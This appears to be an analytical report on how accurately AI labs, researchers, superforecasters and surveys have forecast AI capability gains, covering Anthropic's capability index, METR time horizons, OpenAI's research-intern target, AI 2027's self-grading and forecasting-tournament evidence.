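Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average number of steps completed less than doubled, while complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic was not simply aiming for this increase, since it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity. A forecaster who tracked only complete exploits would have seen almost no successes before the jump. Tracking steps would have given some warning, because the weaker models already completed a quarter to a third of them, but a forecaster could not have predicted 99 complete exploits from the step counts.

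### Whether anyone at Anthropic predicted it

According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. The company was concerned enough that, for the first time, it arranged a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the card.

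This warning led to a useful precaution. However, Anthropic doesn't mention a prediction made before training began in either its account of the release decision or its analysis of the trend. It introduced its slope-ratio tracking with this model, so there was no earlier published series to forecast from. Even after measuring the jump, the company wrote that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

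Some staff may well have predicted the gains privately. Anthropic traced them to particular research advances, and researchers normally test such advances on small models before using them in an expensive run. The people who ran those tests probably expected a better model than the trend line implied. Without a dated record, outsiders can't tell how far above the trend line those researchers expected the model to be.

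Anthropic had forecasts in writing by the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw at Anthropic, which includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics". This is the best public evidence that Anthropic forecasts specific measurements, but the list gives neither the predictions nor their accuracy.

### Above the line and on trend

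Anthropic released its next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) placed it above the historical trend line in one passage and on the expected trend in others. The descriptions use different baselines, so they can both be correct.

Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. The best version of Mythos Preview had scored 158.9 nine weeks earlier. Using the old slope of 13.6 points a year, three baselines give these approximate forecasts:

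| Baseline | Forecast for Mythos 5 | Where its score falls |
|---|---|---|
| The trend before Mythos Preview | 155.5 | 5.8 points above |
| The old slope, starting from Mythos Preview | 161.3 | On the line |
| Twice the old slope, starting from Mythos Preview | 163.6 | 2.3 points below |

Anthropic chose the second interpretation, arguing that Mythos Preview had been a single step up and that progress had then continued at its old rate. If the jump had been the start of compounding acceleration, the next model should have been even further above the earlier trend line, but it was not.

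The score fits that interpretation closely, but the test was weak. Over nine weeks, the forecasts for progress at the old rate and at double that rate differ by only about 2.3 points, and both are well within the interval around Mythos 5's score, which extends about 4 points each way. The two models share many benchmarks, so the difference between their scores may be more certain than the separate intervals imply. Even so, the forecasts would have taken about three and a half months to differ by 4 points.

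A forecast would have set the baseline before Anthropic saw the score. If Anthropic had written in April that it expected the next frontier model to score 161 with an unchanged slope and 164 with a doubled one, readers could have compared the actual score with both. Anthropic instead chose the baseline afterward, so the same score could support either description.

METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also considered the model roughly on trend. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

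### The index after June

Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest score yet, though statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. It was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change in slope, but called the evidence inconclusive.

Anthropic also left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier. That judgement is reasonable, since Opus 5 led by less than a point. But the intervals for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview overlap too, and Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as an advance. A rule fixed beforehand, such as a minimum lead, would leave less room for choices that favour one conclusion.

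Later estimates made the acceleration harder to dismiss as a one-time jump. Mowshowitz reports that a later card, for a Haiku model, gave a ratio of about 1.7, and that METR, which spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic, got about 1.9 once it included unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate covers the period since October 2025 and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

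METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of data and method. Including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On balance, the later evidence fits a change of slope better than the single step that Anthropic described in June, but the size of the change remains uncertain.

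Anthropic's private view in August was also less confident than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean 1.3. In the version METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

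This matters for forecasting because a company that can't tell whether its research is already moving twice as fast will have trouble predicting when that will happen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic came closer to a public forecast in November, when it wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That wording sets no date by which the statement could be proved wrong. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold.

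### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target.

OpenAI counted a system as a research intern if it could handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a set of tasks or a limit on human direction. Systems that succeed on 20% and 90% of such tasks could both satisfy it.

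Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI was therefore judging its own prediction, which could distort the result even without any dishonesty. Its staff had eleven months to build towards the target, and the definition was loose enough that they could choose when to declare it met.

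The announcement included several measurements:

- By mid-August, the research division used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the figure had been below 1.
- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, spent more than $600 a day on agents at public prices.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the computing power available had grown too.

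These figures show that researchers were using agents heavily. As eWeek notes, the ratio of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the ratio as one that runs for eight hours and succeeds. OpenAI cautioned that measures such as the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

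An outsider could have made a similar prediction from public data. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If time horizons doubled every four months from then on, they would reach about 22 hours, or almost three working days, by September 2026. At the average rate since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, they would reach about 9 hours. OpenAI's target of a few days was close to the faster trend. Even if an independent judge agreed that OpenAI had met it, that would be little evidence that OpenAI forecasts better than someone with METR's graph.

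The target was still worth publishing because it had a date and people could argue about whether OpenAI had met it. They can't do that with a warning that a future model "could" be dangerous. OpenAI could make the 2028 prediction much more informative by choosing the tasks and the required success rate now and letting an outside group run the test.

### How long a task OpenAI's agents can finish

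The announcement's most useful data concern tasks that researchers gave to agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours.

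If more than half of the successes involved help, agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without it, whatever their overall success rate. The agents' average time horizon on OpenAI's own work over this period was therefore no more than about 8 hours, and possibly well below 4, by METR's usual standard of 50% success with the model working alone.

Outside estimates were higher. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours early in the year, and by the autumn its estimates for the best models had reached about a working week. Part of the gap comes from timing, because OpenAI's figure averages six months in which its agents were improving. The rest could be because time horizons overstate how well agents do real research, or because OpenAI's figure understates what its agents can do alone.

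METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while a researcher's request may be vague and depend on things the agent has never been told. But a researcher might also interrupt an agent out of impatience or after a change of mind, when the agent might have succeeded if left to continue. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and researchers presumably avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, both of which would make the agents look better.

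OpenAI could resolve much of this by picking some tasks at random and asking researchers not to intervene in them. Until someone does that, extending METR's trend predicts performance only on tasks like METR's. Forecasters should expect agents to do worse on ordinary research, but nobody has measured well how much worse.

Internal tracking has also led OpenAI to act on a danger it had not publicly predicted. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and the company restricted work on the model to more secure systems. The computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. OpenAI had already built a version of the model by then, so the finding came too late to affect the decision to train it.

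### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

All of these records depend on tests that can still distinguish between strong models, and such tests are running out. Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous abilities, reasoning that a model that failed them could not automate research. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of the tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them for this purpose and continued to report the scores only to compare models.

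Even those comparisons were shaky. In June Anthropic found that scores on one of these tasks, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster, had depended on which processor each run was assigned. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose by 46% and Opus 4.6's by 2%. A forecast based on the old scores would have extended a trend that was partly due to differences in hardware. Scores on Anthropic's capability index also shift slightly with every card, because the company adds data and recalculates all of them, so a forecast in index points has to name the version of the index.

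Time horizons have similar problems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is so wide because METR's tasks were nearly saturated. The top of the range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the recent pace, so almost any sensible forecast for this model would have fallen inside it.

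A forecaster can be fairly confident about how fast METR's time horizon has grown without knowing exactly how long it is. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly, though many of these times come from a few attempts or an educated guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3.

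Each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range could make later progress look more certain than it was.

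In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's attempt to address some of these limits with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can mark, but did less well on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index built mostly from automatically marked tests could therefore keep rising steeply while the abilities that research depends on improve more slowly.

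Harder tests are also slower and more expensive, so outside evaluators increasingly rely on what the lab tells them. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on work that can be checked. METR based this judgment mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on answers from Anthropic's staff. This may be the best method available, but an outside assessor can't grade a forecast independently if the lab supplies both the forecast and much of the evidence about the outcome.

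### Which of these records are forecasts

| Record | When it was made | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio for Mythos Preview | After training | Detection |
| Early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable | During training | Warning, with no published number |
| Four staff who gave a 50% chance of replacing a junior colleague | After training, about work over the next three months | Forecast, but too non-committal to test |
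| Mythos 5 described as on trend | After training | Detection, with a baseline chosen afterwards |
| OpenAI's evidence about Astra's cybersecurity skills | After a version of the model existed | Detection |
| OpenAI's research intern | Eleven months before the deadline | Forecast and target, graded by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's full AI researcher | More than two years before the deadline | Forecast and target, still open |
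| Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics | By October 2026 | Forecasts, unpublished |

Most of the published evidence shows Anthropic and OpenAI detecting capabilities in models that already exist. This detection has practical value, since both companies tightened their precautions in response to it, but it can't show that their tracking lets them predict what a new model will be able to do. The two dated public predictions are OpenAI's, and they concern products the company was trying to build.

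Of the forecasts discussed here, only Anthropic's unpublished ones are known to cover specific measurements of a future model. METR, an outside organisation, has already seen them, so it could score them once that model exists and, if Anthropic allowed it, publish the result.

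## Scored forecasts by lab insiders, researchers and professional forecasters

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet score the forecasts METR saw there, but some of the many public predictions made about AI since 2022 have passed their deadlines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well different groups had predicted the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred, as did the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

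If that ranking is right, insiders forecast better than outsiders. But the top-ranked forecasters weren't answering the same questions as everyone else, and they knew things about upcoming models that outsiders didn't. Their companies' forecasting procedures may not have contributed to their advantage.

### Predictions for 2025 by 421 volunteers

The most useful outside benchmark for a lab is probably an AI Digest survey that required no inside information. The site collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, mostly through social media and its mailing list (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI assessed the results a year later and described the respondents as fairly junior. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

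The last column uses the skill formula from earlier, with a forecast of no change as the comparator:

| Benchmark | Best score known by January 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
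| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 62% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.62 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 45% | 62% | 82% | 0.46 |

The skill figures overstate how well the respondents did, because they compare the forecasts with a baseline of no change, which is easy to beat in a field that moves this fast. Even so, the error on FrontierMath a year ahead was less than a point, and a lab would struggle to do better. The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast was also too high.

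The FrontierMath result also shows how much one piece of information can improve a forecast. The best published score was 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI then announced that its new model, o3, had scored 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later forecast much higher scores. An OpenAI employee who had seen o3's score a few days early could therefore have beaten the typical outsider without any forecasting method, but would have lost most of that advantage once the company published the score. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see all but 50 of the problems and solutions, which gave it a further advantage on this benchmark.

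Poor information hurt the Cybench forecast as well. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI also found that some respondents had not extrapolated the trend, and that others expected labs not to disclose high cybersecurity scores.

#### Risk levels and revenue

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Epoch AI judged that all three increases happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

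That average depends heavily on how the CBRN question is resolved. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and AI Digest at first said this made the question impossible to resolve. Epoch AI later resolved it as yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition. Without that question, the average falls to 0.14. A fourth question, on persuasion, was left unresolved because OpenAI had dropped the category.

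Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Outdated information again caused part of the error, because AI Digest gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure would still give only $19.2 billion, so better data would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

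### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run two larger exercises. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts from one of them, which 169 people made between June and October 2022. The group included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

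The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, including MMLU. They were even further off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance by the end of 2025 and specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI achieved it in July of that year. The specialists' Brier score on that question was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95 (lower is better), so knowing the subject helped slightly.

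The institute's second exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded in August and September 2025. The experts included 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Because only about a fifth of the experts worked in industry, and not necessarily at a company that trains leading models, a good score for the experts would not show that lab insiders forecast well.

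Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has set some of its forecasts beside the results:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, and less from most others | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, and less from the average panelist | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours from most, 6 hours from Todd | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
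| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% from most | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath row looks odd next to the AI Digest survey. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's volunteers correctly predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. More than six months later, most of a carefully chosen panel predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026. The panel did far worse despite having newer information and a better-organised process. The volunteers had chosen to take part in a survey about rapid AI progress, so they were probably more optimistic to begin with.

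LEAP's members also disagreed widely with one another. The most optimistic quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. If Todd's figure refers to the same section, models had nearly reached 60% by the end of 2025, when most superforecasters still thought that score was more than four years away.

Todd traces his own errors to two habits. He set his forecasts about halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one that followed, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also projected low scores forward by adding points when he should have multiplied. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding 2 points every six months gives 12% after another two years, while doubling every six months gives 64%. Both rules fit the first two scores, so a forecaster who sees only those has to decide which rule applies.

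### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September, according to Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, roughly 29 years after they answered in December 2024. AI solved a major open problem after 21 months, which most of the researchers must have thought very unlikely.

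The LEAP experts answered a slightly easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help someone else to solve it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median as a 60% chance by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that would be about 4% for the first year, when it happened. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

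There is still some gap. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts AI's success rate on well-defined research problems at about 90%, but also gives results for 49 problems in the FrontierMath collection that nobody had solved when Epoch AI posed them:

| Importance of the problem | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

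AI alone solved five of these problems, and people working with AI solved the other five. The overall success rate was 20%, compared with Todd's figure of 94% on FrontierMath's ordinary problems. Success doesn't fall steadily as problems become more important, so a forecaster could not have used AI's results on the minor problems to predict which major one it would solve.

Surveys of AI researchers don't always underestimate the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which covered 32 milestones, and judged their overall expectations about right six years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 survey and the one in October 2023, which suggests that the 2022 forecast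 wasn't very firm.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about AI progress that a small group published in April 2025. One of its lead authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group graded its own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that, overall, progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the pace in the story.

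The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%. The error was 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by only 2.5, so the forecast's skill was −3.2. The prediction looks better when judged by timing, because models passed 85% between January and April 2026, about six to ten months late.

The authors' revenue forecasts were slightly too low at first. They expected the leading company to reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The gap then widened. Todd notes that the story has the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

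Some of the grades depend on choices that the authors made afterwards. They got 65% by averaging within categories first. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but almost half of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred the lower figure. This is some evidence of their honesty, since the lower figure makes their own forecast look worse.

The time horizon forecast is harder to grade because the result depends on which curve is used. METR's figures grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors published, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model that matched the story. A strict score would use the published curve, though the corrected one is better for judging the underlying model.

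At the start of 2026, the predictions in *AI 2027* looked about a third too fast, but by August progress looked closer to them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), cited by Todd, puts the overall pace at 70–90% of what *AI 2027* predicted. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, made new predictions on 14 January 2026. At the time, the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

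In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below her forecast for the end of the year, but more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year had already happened, with ten months left. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

METR's measurement for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been barely better than the previous one or might already have exceeded the forecast for the end of the year. Cotra relied partly on simpler evidence. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

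Her second guess may turn out further off than her first. If the best models' horizon is now about a working week, or 40 hours, her January median was about 0.7 doublings too low and her March guess is 1.3 doublings too high. This could still change, because METR has changed its tasks since she made these guesses and the year has a few weeks left.

Benchmarks like these may also mislead readers about which forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their agents complete in real work. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from the models' general capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of about five doublings. The figures implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long.

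Part of this gap arises because staff give agents vague requests and often interrupt them, which also made OpenAI's earlier figures hard to interpret. But these problems probably don't explain all five doublings. Forecasters who looked too cautious about mathematics and programming contests may have been about right, or even too optimistic, about ordinary research work.

### What company leaders predicted

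Company leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and essays, so anyone who scores them has to decide which remarks to count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only one came true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the four misses came from people running AI companies:

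| Who | When | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |

*2025 in AI predictions*, a list of dated forecasts by jessicata, also includes Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of the code by September 2025 at the latest and might be writing essentially all of it by March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant. The share could be close to the predicted level among Anthropic's own engineers but far below it across the software industry.

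Altman's prediction is just as hard to grade, because "join the workforce" might mean that a few programmers hand work to an agent or that companies hire fewer people. *AI 2027* also predicted that agents would appear in 2025, impressive but unreliable, and its team marked this as roughly correct. Musk kept the same forecast and moved the date. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him expecting "digital superintelligence" in 2025 or, failing that, "next year for sure", which gives him until the end of this month.

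Differences in scoring explain most of the gap between the record of three misses out of three and Todd's view that the leaders were only a little too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months happened in six to 18 months. By that standard, Amodei's forecast would be in line with the others if it had come true by September 2026.

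But Todd's rule favors the leaders. An 18-month wait is three times as long as they predicted, an error of about 1.6 doublings. That is still much smaller than the AI researchers' error on mathematics, where they expected a wait about 17 times as long as the real one. Neither comparison is fair, because Todd compares the leaders' general record with one of the researchers' worst answers, and AI Forecast Ledger picked the leaders' most prominent claims.

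One of the few accurate early forecasts of AI progress in mathematics came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Todd credits him with predicting this kind of progress in July 2025. The critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

#### Bets inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Olympiad result is the best-known case in which insiders may have predicted a jump in capabilities. In July 2025 an experimental model reached gold-medal standard, and staff had reportedly bet on the outcome beforehand. Noam Brown, who worked on the project, wrote after the announcement that people at a leading lab usually know what is coming months before anyone else, but that this result surprised many OpenAI researchers.

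Brown's account supports the idea that insiders have better information, but it also suggests that this information doesn't reach everyone at the lab. The people training the model could see its practice scores, while a colleague on another team might have known little more than an outsider.

A bet with written terms makes a good forecast. An employee who offers 2-to-1 odds against a gold medal must think the chance is at most about one in three. With a full list of bets, including those the optimists lost, anyone could compare OpenAI's staff with the specialists who gave 8.6% in 2022. The comparison would still be unfair to the specialists because they answered three years earlier.

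### Better information, well-timed optimism or a better process

Private information clearly improves forecasts. The strongest evidence is the change in FrontierMath forecasts after o3, because AI Digest asked the same question in the same way before and after OpenAI released one number. The advantage is probably large for a model that already exists inside a lab and smaller for one not yet trained.

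Temperament could explain the rest. Suppose one forecaster always says that the next milestone is a year away, and another always says three years. When milestones take 15 months, the first is off by 3 months and the second by 21. If progress slows until they take 33 months, the first is off by 21 months and the second by 3. Neither forecaster can tell a fast period from a slow one, but the one whose usual answer is closer in a given period will look like an expert.

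Company leaders have reasons to always predict rapid progress, since they need to attract investors and staff. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that this makes their statements weak evidence, and recalls that Amodei once gave two to three years for something that sounded like human-level AI. If leaders always predict rapid progress, being right over 18 months of rapid progress doesn't show whether they have any skill.

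Adding more questions doesn't help much with this problem. AI Digest found that people who were optimistic on one question tended to be optimistic on most of the others. When progress is fast, the same people therefore score well on many questions, and ten correct answers may reflect little more than one correct guess about the speed of progress.

Some evidence suggests that temperament is not the full explanation. Epoch AI split AI Digest's respondents into those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group made higher benchmark forecasts but was about as accurate as the second, which did very slightly better. In 2025, at least, greater optimism gave no advantage within a group that was already optimistic.

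Ordinary lab employees, like their bosses, are more optimistic about AI than the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's survey of its own staff and US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

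The two groups held similar views of what AI can already do, which is a little surprising if secret knowledge explains the difference in their forecasts. Their experiences of using it differed more: 59% of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who use AI at work. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic. Nobody can score these answers until 2030, and even then results from one period will not show whether staff had better insight or were just more inclined to expect rapid progress.

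None of these exercises compares insiders who follow a structured forecasting method with insiders who don't. LEAP uses a structured process, but few of its participants are insiders. Anthropic surveyed many insiders but asked only what they expected. The leaders published no method for their predictions, and OpenAI's research-intern target was partly a forecast and partly a plan.

AI Digest's survey came closest to an experiment, but this was accidental, and the information available to forecasters changed, not the process they used. To test the effect of process, a lab could ask 60 employees with the same access to predict its next model's scores. Half, chosen at random, would work through base rates and small-model results in a set order, while the other half would just write down a number. Other organisations have run similar trials, mostly on questions about world events and business.

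## Field evidence from forecasting programmes in other organisations

The closest thing to such a trial took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different ways of working, so differences between the groups of volunteers were unlikely to come from talent or prior knowledge. Comparisons between a lab's staff and outsiders cannot rule out those explanations.

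### Training and teamwork

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. Not counting traders in separate prediction markets, 1,593 people gave probabilities in the first year and 943 in the second. The 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, stayed open for about 100 days on average.

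Some volunteers took a 45-minute online course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends carefully and watch for overconfidence. Others took a course on imagining alternative scenarios, and a control group had no training. Separately, some volunteers worked alone and others worked in teams of up to 25, whose members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning on a website.

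The tournament's Brier score ran from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions this is double the version used earlier, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5. These are average scores by when in a question's life people made the forecast:

| Year | Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
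| 1 | Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first year, halfway through the time a question was open, training alone cut the error score by 10%, and training combined with teamwork cut it by 25%. But forecasting later helped more than training did. The scores of untrained people working alone improved by 0.13 between the first week and the last, while training improved first-week scores by only 0.04. A lab testing a forecasting programme would therefore have to compare forecasts made at the same lead time.

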